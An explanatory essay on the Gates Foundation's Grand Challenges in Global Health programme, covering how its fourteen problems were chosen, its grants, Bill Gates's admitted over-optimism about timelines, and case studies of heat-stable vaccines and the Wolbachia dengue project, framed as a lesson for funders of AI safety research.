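# The Gates Foundation's Grand Challenges in Global Health: a missed timetable and its lessons for directed AI safety research

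## What was Grand Challenges in Global Health, and how were its fourteen problems chosen?

Grand Challenges in Global Health was a research grant programme that the Bill & Melinda Gates Foundation launched in January 2003. It paid scientists to work on fourteen named problems, each an obstacle to preventing, treating or measuring disease in poor countries. The foundation provided most of the money, committing $450 million, and the first grant offers went out in June 2005. The projects ranged from vaccines that need no refrigeration to mosquitoes that cannot pass on dengue fever. In 2014 Bill Gates admitted that he had been naive about how long such work would take. His mistake is relevant to other funders who start by naming a goal and then look for people to reach it, including some who pay for AI safety research (research meant to keep AI systems from causing serious harm).

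### The launch, and a model from mathematics

Gates announced the programme on 26 January 2003 at the World Economic Forum, the annual meeting of political and business leaders in Davos, Switzerland. The US State Department reprinted the foundation's announcement in USINFO's *Gates Foundation Grant Targets Worst Global Health Problems* (2003). The case for the programme began from an estimate by the Global Forum on Health Research that only 10 percent of medical research went to the diseases behind 90 percent of the world's health burden. Gates offered $200 million, which went to the Foundation for the National Institutes of Health, a charity that the US Congress set up to raise private funds for the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the government's medical research agency. The NIH promised advice and expertise, and agreed to look for related work that public money could pay for.

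The idea of a list came from the German mathematician David Hilbert, who put 23 unsolved problems to his colleagues in 1900. Mantell (2003), reporting the launch for SciDev.Net, wrote that Gates hoped a list would stimulate global health research as Hilbert's had stimulated mathematics. Varmus's memoir, *The Art and Politics of Science* (2009), traces the plan to Gates and Richard Klausner, who then ran the foundation's global health programme, and counts all but a few of Hilbert's problems as solved within several decades. The Gates Foundation's *Grand Challenges in Global Health Retrospective (2005-2015)* (2016) instead reports that many were solved, many have solutions that mathematicians still dispute, and a few turned out to have no solution. Hilbert's list was an odd model for a programme of five-year grants, because he had no money to give and set no deadline, and the answers took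 decades.

Hilbert also worked alone, which nobody in global health could plausibly do. Klausner therefore asked Harold Varmus, a Nobel laureate in cancer research and former director of the NIH, to chair an international board of senior scientists who would choose the problems and then oversee the grants. The early plan was for a top ten, due that summer, according to The Scientist's *Gates grants*. The foundation gave four examples of possible entries: new approaches to preventing and treating HIV, mosquitoes that cannot transmit disease, protection for children against diarrhoea and respiratory infections, and better ways to deliver combinations of micronutrients. The first and third only name diseases that need a solution, and the board soon decided that it wanted something narrower.

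### What counted as a grand challenge

On 1 May 2003, the board asked the world's scientists for ideas. Its advertisement defined a grand challenge as a request for one particular advance in science or technology. The advance had to clear away a major obstacle to dealing with a serious health problem in poor countries, and it had to be feasible and likely to make a difference worldwide. *Grand Challenges in Global Health* (Varmus, Klausner and colleagues, 2003), the *Science* article that announced the final list, acknowledges that the board struggled with the definition throughout.

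They explain a grand challenge mainly by contrast with a "big problem", such as HIV/AIDS, malnutrition, poor access to medical care or lack of money. A grand challenge is narrower. It directs investigators to one breakthrough that would remove a bottleneck on an imagined path to solving a big problem, and preferably several. In childhood vaccination, for example, the big problem was that 27 million children a year in developing countries were missing basic immunisations, according to the Gates Foundation's *Grand Challenges in Global Health Initiative Selects 43 Groundbreaking Research Projects* (2005). One of the bottlenecks was cold storage, since most vaccines spoil without it and many clinics have no electricity. The challenge was therefore to prepare vaccines that do not need refrigeration. The goal and the obstacle it would remove are clear even to someone who does not know how to do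 the chemistry.

In *directed* research of this kind, the funder names the goal and pays people to reach it. In *investigator-led* research, the scientists who apply for the money also choose the questions. *Decade of Innovation* (D'Argenio and Tesfagiorgis, 2016), an essay on the foundation's own site, makes a similar distinction, saying that the programme began from a list of big goals, while other grant programmes began from particular projects or scientists. Applicants chose their own methods, an approach the Gates Foundation later described as "specifying the goal rather than the way to reach it". The goals themselves grew out of suggestions from scientists, so the programme was less top-down than the word "directed" may suggest.

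A successful proposal had to foresee what the board called a critical path past a clearly defined roadblock. This requirement excluded what Varmus and colleagues called the "broad field-building and exploratory research that usually underlies breakthroughs". They also put capacity building outside the programme's remit, such as more laboratories in poor countries, more money for the study of global health and more professional training.

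The board wanted breakthroughs but declined to fund the kind of work that, by its own leaders' account, breakthroughs usually come from. That is strange to find in a founding document, but the board had a reason. It saw an advantage in solutions that people could already picture and that had a high chance of working, and it thought the critical-path formula suited medical problems that scientists understood well enough to say what needed doing, if not yet how. The plan therefore depended on that understanding, which varied a great deal across the fourteen problems the board chose.

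### From 1,048 ideas to fourteen

The call for ideas stayed open until 20 July and brought in 1,048 submissions from 75 countries, which were then sorted by topic and by how well each met the criteria. As Varmus and colleagues acknowledge, the spread of topics on the final list reflects the spread of eligible submissions. Before the board met, its executive committee of Varmus, Klausner and the NIH director Elias Zerhouni merged closely similar, well-regarded submissions into single proposals.

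The full board had 20 members from 13 countries. Several ran large public health bodies. Anthony Fauci headed the American infectious disease institute, Julie Gerberding headed the Centers for Disease Control, and Julio Frenk was Mexico's health minister. Others came from universities and research institutes in Ghana, Malaysia, China, Thailand, France and elsewhere, and one came from the drug company GlaxoSmithKline. The board met on 17 and 18 August 2003 at a conference centre in Virginia, and Varmus remembers the meeting as exhausting.

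Each candidate was written up in the same format, with a short statement of the background, the roadblock and the challenge itself, followed by a list of possible benefits and sometimes the diseases to tackle first. Two or more board members presented each candidate aloud, and the whole board discussed it. The board made all its decisions by oral consensus, which produces no scores, so an outsider cannot tell which challenges were obvious choices and which were narrowly selected.

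Varmus and colleagues do list the questions that came up in the room:

- Does the proposal describe a difficult and discrete roadblock?
- Would it take creative solutions, and would anyone send in grant proposals worth funding?
- Is there already so much work on the problem that a grand challenge would be redundant?
- If someone met the challenge, what would change, and for which diseases?
- Would the result suit poorer parts of the world?

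These are sensible questions, but none of them concerns how long a solution might take to develop or how long it would then take to reach patients.

The seven goals that organise the list came from groupings the board noticed partly during the selection but mostly after it. No goal or challenge deals with a single disease, which the board took as a sign that it had done what it set out to do. Infectious disease still dominates the list, for two reasons. Infections account for the widest health gaps between rich and poor countries, and scientists know what causes them, so they can name the technical obstacles more easily than they can for poorly understood conditions. Choosing problems by whether their obstacles can be named will tend to favour fields where people can already name them. The board discussed chronic non-infectious diseases, clean water and adequate food at length, but left them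 to later workshops and possible later challenges.

### The fourteen challenges

The foundation and its partner published the list in October 2003. The table shortens the challenges from the Gates Foundation's *Fourteen Grand Challenges in Global Health Announced in $200 Million Initiative*. The projects and sums come from a background paper that Grand Challenges in Global Health issued with the first grant offers in June 2005. The last column adds up the individual grants listed there. A live attenuated vaccine contains a weakened form of the living germ, and an antigen is a substance, usually part of the germ, that the immune system learns to recognise.

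| Goal | Challenge | One project and its grant | All grants, June 2005 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Improve childhood vaccines | 1. Make vaccines that work in a single dose, soon after birth | One-dose pneumonia vaccine using weakened *Salmonella* (Arizona State University), $14.8 million | 2 grants, $20.4 million |
| | 2. Make vaccines that need no refrigeration | Vaccines inside heat-resistant bacterial spores (Tufts University), $5 million | 3 grants, $14.6 million |
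| | 3. Deliver vaccines without needles | Measles vaccine as an inhalable powder (Aktiv-Dry), $19.5 million | 5 grants, $38.0 million |
| Create new vaccines | 4. Find reliable ways to test live attenuated vaccines in animals or other models | Mice with immune systems close to the human one (Yale University), $17 million | 3 grants, $27.9 million |
| | 5. Work out how to design antigens that give protective immunity | Weakened malaria parasite as a vaccine (Seattle Biomedical Research Institute), $13.5 million | 4 grants, $57.2 million |
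| | 6. Learn which immune responses protect against disease | Genetics of natural resistance to malaria (University of Oxford), $16.4 million | 6 grants, $81.6 million |
| Control insects that spread disease | 7. Reduce or disable populations of disease-carrying insects by genetic means | Inherited bacterium that kills mosquitoes before they can pass on dengue (University of Queensland), $6.7 million | 4 grants, $37.7 million |
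| | 8. Reduce or disable populations of disease-carrying insects by chemical means | Repellents that act on the malaria mosquito's sense of smell (Vanderbilt University), $8.5 million | 3 grants, $16.2 million |
| Improve nutrition | 9. Put a full range of nutrients that the body can absorb into one staple crop | Golden Rice with more vitamins, iron and zinc (Albert-Ludwigs University), $11.3 million | 4 grants, $36.8 million |
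| Improve drug treatment of infectious diseases | 10. Find drugs, and ways to deliver them, that give microbes little chance to become resistant | Medicines that strengthen the body's general defences (University of British Columbia), $8.7 million | 2 grants, $10.7 million |
| Cure latent and chronic infections | 11. Find therapies that cure latent infections | Drugs against latent tuberculosis (Imperial College London), $20 million | 1 grant, $20.0 million |
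| | 12. Use the immune system to cure chronic infections | Engineered immune cells against HIV (California Institute of Technology), $13.9 million | 4 grants, $41.2 million |
| Measure health accurately and cheaply in developing countries | 13. Find ways to measure the health of whole populations | Estimates of causes of death from incomplete records (Harvard University), $18.8 million | 1 grant, $18.8 million |
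| | 14. Find ways to test a patient for several conditions or germs on the spot | Hand-held device for a range of blood tests (University of Washington), $15.4 million | 1 grant, $15.4 million |

The six vaccine challenges took 23 of the 43 grants and about 55 percent of the money. The largest share, nearly a fifth, went to challenge 6, whose goal was to gain knowledge. One of its six projects set out to analyse the immune systems and genes of a group of Kenyan sex workers who had stayed free of HIV despite repeated exposure. This was effectively exploratory research, done in the hope of later guiding the development of a vaccine. The tuberculosis grant under challenge 11 aimed to produce a drug, but the team first had to understand the basic biology of latency, the state in which the infection lies dormant. The critical-path rule was looser in practice than on paper, and some projects started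 far from a usable vaccine or drug.

### How the grants worked

After the list was published, the Foundation for the NIH asked for letters of intent by 9 January 2004. More than 1,500 arrived, again from 75 countries. The organisers invited a little over 400 teams to write full proposals, and seven panels with more than 150 outside experts judged how likely each proposal was to solve its challenge, based on its technical approach and the team's qualifications and management. The executive committee and staff from the two foundations then recommended which proposals should go to negotiation, according to the Gates Foundation's *Announcement to Awards*. In May 2005 Gates added $250 million, citing the number of high-quality proposals. On 27 June the programme offered its first 43 grants, worth $436.6 million in total. Fewer than 3% of the teams that had sent letters received one. Scientists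 in 33 countries took part, but 24 of the 43 projects had a leader in the United States, compared with two in China and one in Kenya.

By then the programme was behind schedule. At Davos the foundation had promised the list for the summer of 2003, but it came out in mid-October. Varmus and colleagues expected to make awards around October 2004, but the offers came eight months later. These delays were small, and they happened in the part of the work that the organisers controlled.

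Institutions, consortia and companies from any country could apply for up to $20 million over five years or less. Grants averaged about $10 million and ranged from $662,000, for a nasal hepatitis B vaccine, to the full $20 million, for work on latent tuberculosis. Some teams had to reach interim results, called milestones, before they received the rest of their money. The teams also wrote global access plans, which set out how people in developing countries could get and use whatever the research produced.

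The programme's stated aim was "deliverable technologies", meaning health tools that work, cost little to make, and are easy to distribute and use in poor countries. A five-year research grant covers only part of the work needed to produce one. The work starts with *proof of concept*, the first demonstration, usually in a laboratory or a small trial, that an idea can work. *Translation* is the set of steps from that demonstration to a product in use, which Gates listed in *How can philanthropy transform medicine?* (World Economic Forum, 2014) as clinical trials, regulatory approval, manufacturing and distribution. *Adoption* is a separate step, in which governments, clinics, companies or communities decide to use the finished product.

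The dengue project under challenge 7 shows how far a proof of concept can be from translation. In June 2005 the plan was to put a life-shortening bacterium into mosquitoes and test the approach on controlled populations in the laboratory. Good results there would be a proof of concept. Translation would require open-air trials, a regulator's permission, a way to breed the insects in bulk and, finally, a city's agreement to their release in its streets. The grant, as the programme described it in 2005, paid for the laboratory stage.

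The Gates Foundation contributed $450 million, of which the Foundation for the NIH managed $200 million. The Wellcome Trust, a British medical research charity, contributed $27.1 million, and the Canadian Institutes of Health Research, a government agency, contributed $4.5 million. Experts from all four bodies ran the programme together.

### Why the numbers differ

Accounts of the programme differ on how many grants there were and what they cost, mostly because people counted at different dates or counted different things.

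The first round of offers comprised 43 grants worth $436.6 million, with more proposals still under review that day. The total soon rose to 45 grants and $458 million, which people round to $460 million, according to the Gates Foundation's *Grand Challenges in Global Health Grants Awarded* (2005). Yet the foundation's history of the programme and its retrospective both count 44 projects. Singer, Taylor and colleagues, who ran a side project on the ethical, social and cultural questions that the research raised, also give 44 in *Grand Challenges in Global Health* (2007). Their side project is probably the 45th grant, since a World Health Summit document counts 44 research grants plus "an additional supporting project" on those questions. A 2006 article in the vaccine newsletter VAX, *New global vaccine conference to accompany annual Grand Challenges for Global Health*, gives 48 ongoing projects,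 which matches none of the other counts.

The $450 million is the budget the Gates Foundation committed, but press accounts often treat it as the sum of the grants. In 2010, for example, the Deccan Herald described $450 million in five-year grants to 43 projects. British and Canadian money brings the commitment to $481.6 million, the total the foundation gives elsewhere on its Grand Challenges site.

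HeraldNet's *After 10 years, few payoffs from Bill Gates' 'Grand Challenges'* (2014) used the $1 billion figure for everything the foundation had funded under the Grand Challenges name in a decade. By then the name also covered numerous later calls, on subjects from tuberculosis tests to the ways people seek health care, which Buchsbaum's *How Do We Measure the Value of Grand Challenges?* (2014) mentions on the foundation's site. *The New Grand Challenges* (2015), from the philanthropy watchdog NCRP, mistakenly attributes the whole billion to the first projects. A billion dollars across 43 projects would come to about $23 million each, more than the programme allowed for any single grant.

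## What did the foundation expect, and what did it later admit?

The foundation does not appear to have published any forecast, between 2003 and 2005, of when the research would start saving lives. The *Science* article that introduced the fourteen challenges, *Grand Challenges in Global Health*, gives a detailed calendar for distributing the money, but no dates for results and no estimate of how many challenges the grants would meet. The evidence for the foundation's expectations comes from a few remarks made at the time and from what Gates said after events had proved him wrong.

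### Hopes at the start

Varmus came closest to a public forecast. When the list came out in October 2003, he said that solving any one of the challenges could make a dramatic difference to health in the developing world. "We hope to solve several in the course of [the] initiative," he added, according to Mantell's report for SciDev.Net. The initiative had no closing date, although the five-year limit on grants made 2010 a natural time to check. "Solve" was also a loose term, since a team could in principle solve a challenge in the laboratory before any patient benefited.

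The foundation's publicity promised more than laboratory results. The Gates Foundation's *Funding Groundbreaking Research Projects* (2005) gave the aim as "deliverable technologies". The next day a South African newspaper, the Mail & Guardian, reported in *Top scientists get $450m to revolutionise world health* (2005) that the winners would turn their "outside-the-box ideas into practical solutions". Neither text gives a date, but a reader who knew that the grants lasted five years could easily have assumed that the technologies would be ready by the end of them.

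Gates expected results by 2010, though he seems to have revealed this only after the date had passed. In a December 2010 New York Times interview, reprinted by the Deccan Herald, he recalled thinking of vaccines that need no refrigeration: "Wow — we'll have a bunch of thermostable vaccines by 2010." He had also thought that some of the projects would be saving lives by then. His recollection is weaker evidence than a document from the time would be, but it doesn't flatter him, and he had no obvious reason to invent it.

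Several scientists at the foundation's 2010 conference attributed the timetable to Gates's background in the software industry, where computing power constantly doubles, and said biology moves far more slowly. That may explain Gates's own date, but Varmus, a biologist who had run the NIH, also hoped to see several challenges solved while the initiative lasted.

In a SciDev.Net editorial in May 2003, five months before the list appeared, David Dickson compared the new programme to cancer research, where numerous breakthroughs had not stopped cancer rates from rising worldwide. He hoped Grand Challenges would not go the same way. Dickson was worried about the gap between scientific success and better health, which Gates also discussed seven years later.

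### What changed in 2010

The first five-year grants ended in 2010, and the foundation brought the scientists to Seattle that autumn to review their progress. Its leaders became much franker over the following weeks.

In *Discovery Science*, a post published for the conference on 26 October, Gates (2010) wrote mainly about successes and didn't mention being late. He praised James Baker of the University of Michigan for a way of giving vaccines as nasal drops that don't need constant refrigeration, and he singled out grants that had led to partnerships with companies. He also wrote, "Even projects that weren't scientifically successful taught us valuable lessons."

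Tachi Yamada, who by then ran the foundation's global health programme, was blunter at the final conference of Grand Challenges in Global Health. Mungcal (2010), in *Gates Foundation Changes Strategy for Global Health Research*, a report for the development news site Devex, quoted him on the foundation's "very earliest days". "Honestly I don't know if we knew what we were doing," he said. "We were giving away money as fast as we could." Yamada seems to have meant the foundation as a whole, not just this programme. He was criticising hasty spending, which is a different fault from optimism about results and arguably a worse one. Steve Buchsbaum, the deputy director for discovery, added that committing such large sums had made it harder for the foundation to change course quickly.

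The foundation was already moving towards smaller grants and quicker results. The Seattle Times' *Gates Foundation scales back 'grand' plan for global health* (2010) explains that Gates had lost much of his enthusiasm for large, speculative research because of recession and a sense of urgency.

In the December interview, Gates said several times, "We were naïve when we began." He said the heat-stable vaccines were not even close, and he would be surprised to see even one by 2015. He had underestimated how long a product takes to get from the laboratory to clinical trials, then to low-cost manufacturing, then to acceptance in poor countries. He still gave the programme an A for drawing attention to ways that science might save lives, but said of actually saving them, "it'll be more like in 10 years from now". That put the first benefits at about 2020, roughly fifteen years after the first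 grants instead of the five he had once expected.

His praise for Baker's nasal vaccines in October is consistent with his pessimism about heat-stable vaccines in December. Several techniques for keeping vaccines without refrigeration had worked, but none had produced a vaccine that a clinic could order. Anyone who counted working techniques would have thought the programme was doing well.

Gates also estimated that up to two-thirds of the 43 grants, or about 29, had not been renewed or might not be soon. The foundation stopped paying for several different reasons, so this share isn't a failure rate. Some projects were failing scientifically or had run into political obstacles. In other cases someone else had found a better path, or the foundation had changed the goal. The grant to Rafi Ahmed, an Emory University immunologist who studies how immune cells become exhausted during long infections,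 was ending because his project had attracted so much commercial backing.

Renewed funding did not mean a project was close to finishing. The foundation raised its grant for a more nutritious cassava, a root that is a staple for 800 million people, from $7 million to $12 million. The project was meeting its interim goals but still needed about ten more years.

### The anniversary in 2014

Four years later the programme celebrated its tenth anniversary, again in Seattle. In the press release (Gates Foundation, 2014), Gates said he was "delighted with what's happened in the first decade" but added that "we're not satisfied". HeraldNet reported that on stage, before nearly 1,000 people, he used the word "naive" four times to describe himself and the foundation. "I was pretty naive about how long that process would take," he said.

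Reporters were harsher. HeraldNet reported that no project under the Grand Challenges name had yet made a significant contribution to saving lives in the developing world. The Economist's *A new challenge* (2014) took up the comparison with venture capital, in which a few huge successes have to pay for many failures, and found no such successes in the programme. The article's Catalan translation in El Temps, *Un nou repte* (2014), also reports that the Gateses had expected something more spectacular.

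Gates made much the same admission as in 2010, this time under his own name, in a post on his website, Gates Notes. The Gates Foundation lists the post under 9 October 2014, and the World Economic Forum republished it that month. "To be honest, we're not as far along as I hoped a decade ago," he wrote, and he called the road from proof of concept to distribution "even slower and harder than I thought".

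At the anniversary he went further, saying that he and his team had underestimated some of the scientific hurdles and given too little thought to how new technology would be used in countries where millions of people lack clean water and medical care. "One element we found very difficult was this translational aspect," he said.

An example in the post shows how late some of these questions came up. The foundation had asked researchers for a machine that could quickly diagnose HIV, tuberculosis, malaria and other diseases in a clinic with only a few hours of electricity a day. By 2014 several teams had working prototypes. But Gates wrote that the foundation still didn't know how much a diagnosis helps if the patient can't be treated right away, whether anyone could make the machine cheaply enough, or whether the health benefit would justify development costs that might reach hundreds of millions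 of dollars. He expected answers by mid-2015. It would have been cheaper to ask at least the first of these questions before anyone built a prototype.

### The 20 percent

The post also contains the only numerical target Gates is known to have set for the original projects. He wrote that he would be delighted if 20 percent of them were in use and saving lives in five years. Nonprofit Quarterly (2014) quoted the sentence from Gates Notes the same week, so it was in the original. A copy on a personal blog, kulasoft's *Bill Gates' Grand Challenge* (2014), has a sentence that the Forum's version lacks, in which Gates expects much of the other 80 percent to advance science by "eliminating dead ends" or by making discoveries that other ideas can build on. The copy otherwise follows the Forum's text closely, so the sentence is probably his.

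The table puts his dates together with Varmus's hope.

| When | Who | What he expected or hoped for | By when | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2003 | Varmus | Solutions to several of the fourteen challenges | During the initiative, which had no end date | Mantell |
| At the start, as he recalled in 2010 | Gates | A group of heat-stable vaccines | 2010 | Deccan Herald |
| At the start, as he recalled in 2010 | Gates | Some projects saving lives | About 2010 | Deccan Herald |
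| December 2010 | Gates | Some projects saving lives | About 2020 | Deccan Herald |
| October 2014 | Gates | 20 percent of the first projects in use and saving lives | 2019 | World Economic Forum |

The two later dates are nearly the same, so Gates's timetable does not seem to have slipped further between 2010 and 2014. He made his big revision at the five-year mark.

The same percentage appeared at the anniversary with a slightly different meaning. The foundation estimated that 20 percent of the original projects, about nine of them, were on track to have a real-world impact, and Gates said this was in line with what he had expected going in. HeraldNet did not explain how the foundation reached the figure. It was also a forecast from an organisation that had just admitted to being badly wrong about when its projects would pay off. The figure does not follow from the two-thirds estimate of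 2010, which concerned the foundation's own funding decisions, because a project could lose its grant and still reach patients through someone else.

Gates may really have expected about one in five projects to succeed. When he invited proposals he said that no idea was too radical, and a funder who says that presumably expects many failures. In *Grand Challenges Annual Meeting 2023*, Gates (2023) said, "We always expected that most Grand Challenges projects would fail." But in 2003 the board preferred solutions that were likely to work, which suggests he expected more to succeed. There also seems to be no public record of the 20 percent figure from before 2014, and without one nobody can check the claim.

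Even if Gates did expect most projects to fail, that doesn't explain the delay. An investor can be right that one project in five will work and still be wrong by ten years about when. Gates sometimes conflated failure with delay, which can make the delay sound planned. But in 2010 he said he had expected some of the projects to be saving lives already.

### What he did not concede

Gates stood by the decision to back risky science, calling the investment "worth the risk" in October 2010 and promising in 2014 to keep making such investments. He also never said that the board had picked the wrong fourteen problems. David McCoy, a public health expert at Queen Mary University of London, told HeraldNet that the main harm lay in looking for new solutions when barriers still blocked the existing ones, but Gates didn't accept this criticism. His admission about clean water and medical care comes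 close to McCoy's point, but he concluded only that the foundation should have planned better for delivering its technology. McCoy thought the technology was taking attention from health systems.

Gates had better support for his claim that the programme had drawn talented people into a neglected field. "Many, many smart minds are getting involved," he said in 2014, and HeraldNet agreed that the programme was a clear success in this respect. This had been an aim from early on, as Klausner had said in October 2003 that it was high time the world's scientists turned their attention to the health problems of poor countries. But capacity building was outside the programme's remit, so although it could attract scientists to the field, by design it did little to train new ones.

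### Varmus asks for an evaluation

At the anniversary, Varmus asked, "Was the program actually a success?" and answered, "We don't know." He urged the foundation, which is known for its devotion to measurement, to critically evaluate the programme.

That is hard to reconcile with Gates's view that the results were in line with expectations. Gates was relying on an estimate of which projects would eventually succeed. Varmus wanted someone to examine what the money had achieved, and he had no obvious motive for doubting a programme he had helped to design.

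The foundation's next big publication on the subject, its 2015 retrospective, was not the evaluation he wanted. It covers 14 of the 44 projects, so it can explain how individual projects developed but can't give a success rate for the whole portfolio. Michael Waldholz, a former Wall Street Journal reporter, wrote it with a scientific editor, and the Gates Foundation described it in the foreword as "a commentary on the nature of innovation".

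In the foreword, the foundation also turned its admission about time into a general rule. "Things happen later than we think they will," it wrote, but "they change the world more than we thought they would". It could support the first half from its own records, but the second half was a prediction that ten years of grants had done little to confirm. The foundation also called the programme a "generations-long process", a description under which no result could ever be judged late. If that had been the understanding in 2003, Gates would have had no reason to expect anything by 2010.

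In later speeches Gates returned to both ideas. Gates (2018), in *Grand Challenges Annual Meeting*, told an audience in Berlin that "we do not always succeed", but that successes could exceed even the best-case scenario. In 2023 he discussed slow progress again, this time as a problem for others to fix. He asked the World Health Organization to declare more emergencies so that regulators could clear drugs for diseases such as malaria faster. He also asked governments and donors for at least $3 billion more a year, because the later stages of development cost far more than the early ones. He did not say how many of the original projects were in use, although the five years he had given them in 2014 had passed.

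## Where did the time go in four of the projects?

Gates blamed most of the delay on translation, the steps that follow proof of concept. That explains the delay in some projects much better than in others. The causes varied widely across four lines of work from the first round of grants: vaccines that need no refrigeration, bacteria that stop mosquitoes from spreading dengue, a gene that spreads itself through malaria mosquitoes, and a hand-held device for blood tests.

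Four causes account for most of the lost time. The first is *scientific surprise*, when a result in the laboratory or the field forces a team to change its method. The second is *translation*, which can take years even when the science is sound. The third is *dependence on an existing system*, such as the refrigerators and clinics a country already has, because some inventions are of little use until that system changes too. The fourth is *consent and politics*, since residents, regulators or governments can refuse or withdraw permission.

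### Vaccines without refrigerators

Health services move vaccines through a *cold chain*, a series of refrigerators and cool boxes that runs from the factory to the clinic. Grand Challenges in Global Health estimated in its June 2005 list of grants that 151 million doses delivered to developing countries would spoil that year for lack of proper refrigeration. Three teams won grants to work directly on the problem. Several other teams were trying to replace needles with powders and sprays, which might also survive without a refrigerator.

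Abraham Sonenshein of Tufts University planned to put vaccines against diphtheria, tetanus, whooping cough and rotavirus (a cause of severe diarrhoea) inside harmless bacterial spores, the dormant, tough-coated cells that some bacteria form to survive heat and drought. The spores would be distributed in packets for people to mix with water and drink. By 2010 his team had made a spore that carried tetanus vaccine proteins, tolerated heat and cold, and could be given as a nasal spray. The money ran out before he got to the diphtheria and whooping cough vaccines or tested any in people. He told the Deccan Herald that he might switch to veterinary vaccines, since many farmers would like to vaccinate their own cows and pigs.

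Robert Sievers, a chemist at the University of Colorado, dried the measles vaccine into a sugar powder that a child could inhale. The first sugar he tried, modelled on the one that protects dried brine shrimp, didn't work, so he found another. His first idea for an inhaler, a device that vibrated the air like a goose call, also failed. He succeeded with a puffer that suspends the powder in the air inside a small plastic bag, from which the child breathes it in. Sievers had reached his chief goal, but the foundation didn't renew his grant, which had been one of the largest in the programme. He was luckier than Sonenshein in that the Serum Institute of India, the world's biggest vaccine maker, had been a partner from the start and was going to test the powder with him.

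In 2010 the foundation was still funding two methods of making vaccines heat-stable. One attached vaccines to nanoparticles, extremely small particles that the lining of the nostrils can absorb. This was probably the work of James Baker, whose nasal drops Gates had praised that autumn. Baker mixed vaccine into a fine emulsion of oil and water, which carried it through the nasal lining and coated it to protect it from heat. The other method, for a new malaria vaccine, joined genes for proteins of the malaria parasite to a "backbone" taken from a smallpox vaccine and a chimpanzee virus. The result could be dried onto filter paper.

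The foundation dropped methods that worked because most of the savings would come only once no vaccine needed refrigeration. Poor countries already used about a dozen vaccines that did, and donors had spent billions of dollars distributing them, including hundreds of millions from the foundation itself. If one of a clinic's twelve vaccines no longer needs to be cold, the clinic still needs a refrigerator, electricity and refrigerated deliveries for the other eleven. Ending the need for refrigeration would mean repeating the work for every vaccine, with new trials and approvals each time. Meanwhile, every improvement to the cold chain makes vaccines that don't need it less valuable.

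This had nothing to do with biology. In 2003, anyone could have counted the vaccines in a clinic refrigerator and asked how many would have to stop needing cold storage before the clinic could do without the refrigerator.

The argument is weaker for mass campaigns, in which health workers take a single vaccine to everyone in a district, because a vaccine that tolerates a few warm days is then useful on its own. In 2012 regulators approved an existing meningitis vaccine for short periods outside the cold chain. This was much more modest than what Gates had hoped for, but it needed no spores, sugars or nanoparticles.

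The heat-stable vaccine projects spent five years on science and had barely reached human trials when most of the money stopped. The foundation had decided that finishing the vaccines wasn't worth the cost, so they never reached the later steps that Gates blamed for the delay.

### Bacteria against dengue

The dengue project is the most successful of the four, and it succeeded with a different method from the one the foundation had agreed to fund. Scott O'Neill, the Australian biologist who led it, had been interested in a bacterium called *Wolbachia* since he was a graduate student in Brisbane. *Wolbachia* lives inside the cells of more than half of all insect species, mostly without harming them. Mothers pass it to their young through their eggs.

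When a male that carries *Wolbachia* mates with a female that doesn't, her eggs produce no offspring, but a female that carries it can breed with any male. Infected females therefore leave more descendants, and once enough of the local insects carry the bacterium, it can spread through the rest of the population on its own.

O'Neill first planned to engineer *Wolbachia* to produce antibodies against the dengue virus. Grand Challenges' *Modifying Mosquito Population Age Structure to Eliminate Dengue Transmission* (2016), a chapter of the foundation's retrospective, describes the plan as far-fetched. The chapter is a funder's account of a favourite project, but it describes the dead ends openly. *Wolbachia* doesn't occur naturally in *Aedes aegypti*, the mosquito that spreads dengue, and through the 1990s O'Neill couldn't get it to live there. "For the longest time nothing worked," he said.

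In 1997 the geneticist Seymour Benzer described a strain of Wolbachia bacteria, nicknamed "popcorn", that damaged the tissues of fruit flies and killed them early. O'Neill saw that he might not need antibodies. After a mosquito bites someone with dengue, the virus has to develop inside the mosquito and reach its salivary glands before it can infect another person, so only older mosquitoes can transmit it. If popcorn killed mosquitoes young, transmission would stop and the species would survive.

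This plan won the $6.7 million grant. O'Neill said nobody else would have trusted him with so much money without more proof. A graduate student, Conor McMeniman, spent two years injecting *Wolbachia* into 10,000 mosquito embryos. By 2008 the laboratory had a line of mosquitoes that passed the bacterium to their young and lived for 27 days instead of 61.

In parallel experiments, the team infected fruit flies with a virus that normally kills them within days. Flies that also carried popcorn lived twice as long, and the team couldn't find any virus in them. Late in 2008 they found that *Wolbachia* also blocked the dengue virus in mosquitoes, which O'Neill called "totally unexpected". This second way of stopping dengue turned out to be the useful one.

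The popcorn strain failed outdoors. When the team released mosquitoes carrying it in Australia and Vietnam, it spread quickly at first, but the number of carriers later fell sharply. Popcorn weakened the mosquitoes as well as shortening their lives, and fewer of their eggs survived. The team chose another strain, wMel, which blocked the virus somewhat less strongly but left the mosquitoes healthy enough to compete. The grant's official title was "Modifying Mosquito Population Age Structure", but the method now in use doesn't change the population's age structure.

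The programme deserves some credit for letting applicants choose their own methods, which allowed O'Neill to change his mechanism while keeping the same goal. A contract that required short-lived mosquitoes might have kept him on the wrong strain.

#### Permission and release

Before the team could release any mosquitoes, it needed permission from the Australian regulator of pesticides and veterinary medicines, and from the people whose gardens it wanted to use. The grant required O'Neill to deal with ethical, social and cultural concerns. In 2009 CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, spent ten months assessing 50 hazards that might arise over the next thirty years and judged the risks negligible. O'Neill hired a community engagement officer, ran telephone surveys and put up information booths at a county fair and a shopping mall near Cairns, in northern Queensland. A group of residents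 and business owners met the team every month.

All this took about two years but overlapped with other work, including a test in a large greenhouse in late 2010. In 2011 the team began releases in two small towns near Cairns. Within weeks, 20 percent of the mosquito eggs that field workers collected carried *Wolbachia*. By April the share was 90 percent, and by September 98 percent of the local *Aedes aegypti* carried it.

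Six years after the first grants, the mosquitoes were established in the wild. Getting consent hadn't delayed the project much, perhaps because O'Neill asked for it early and each householder could refuse.

#### Evidence that people benefit

Nine more years passed before the World Health Organization (WHO) had trial evidence that the mosquitoes reduced disease in people. The low number of dengue cases around Cairns was consistent with protection, but a fall in one district can have many causes. The team needed a randomised trial in a place where dengue was common. Because mosquitoes fly between houses, the researchers couldn't assign protection to individuals, so they had to allocate whole areas at random and compare them.

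They did this in the Indonesian city of Yogyakarta, where some areas received *Wolbachia* mosquitoes and others did not. The treated areas had 77 percent fewer dengue cases, a figure that the Laotian Times' *Release Launch in the Northern Provinces* (2026) cited when a similar programme began in Laos. In December 2020 the programme's evidence was reviewed by a WHO advisory group that helps developers of new insect-control methods design convincing studies. The group found that the method had public health value, according to WHO's regional office for the Americas, PAHO (2023).

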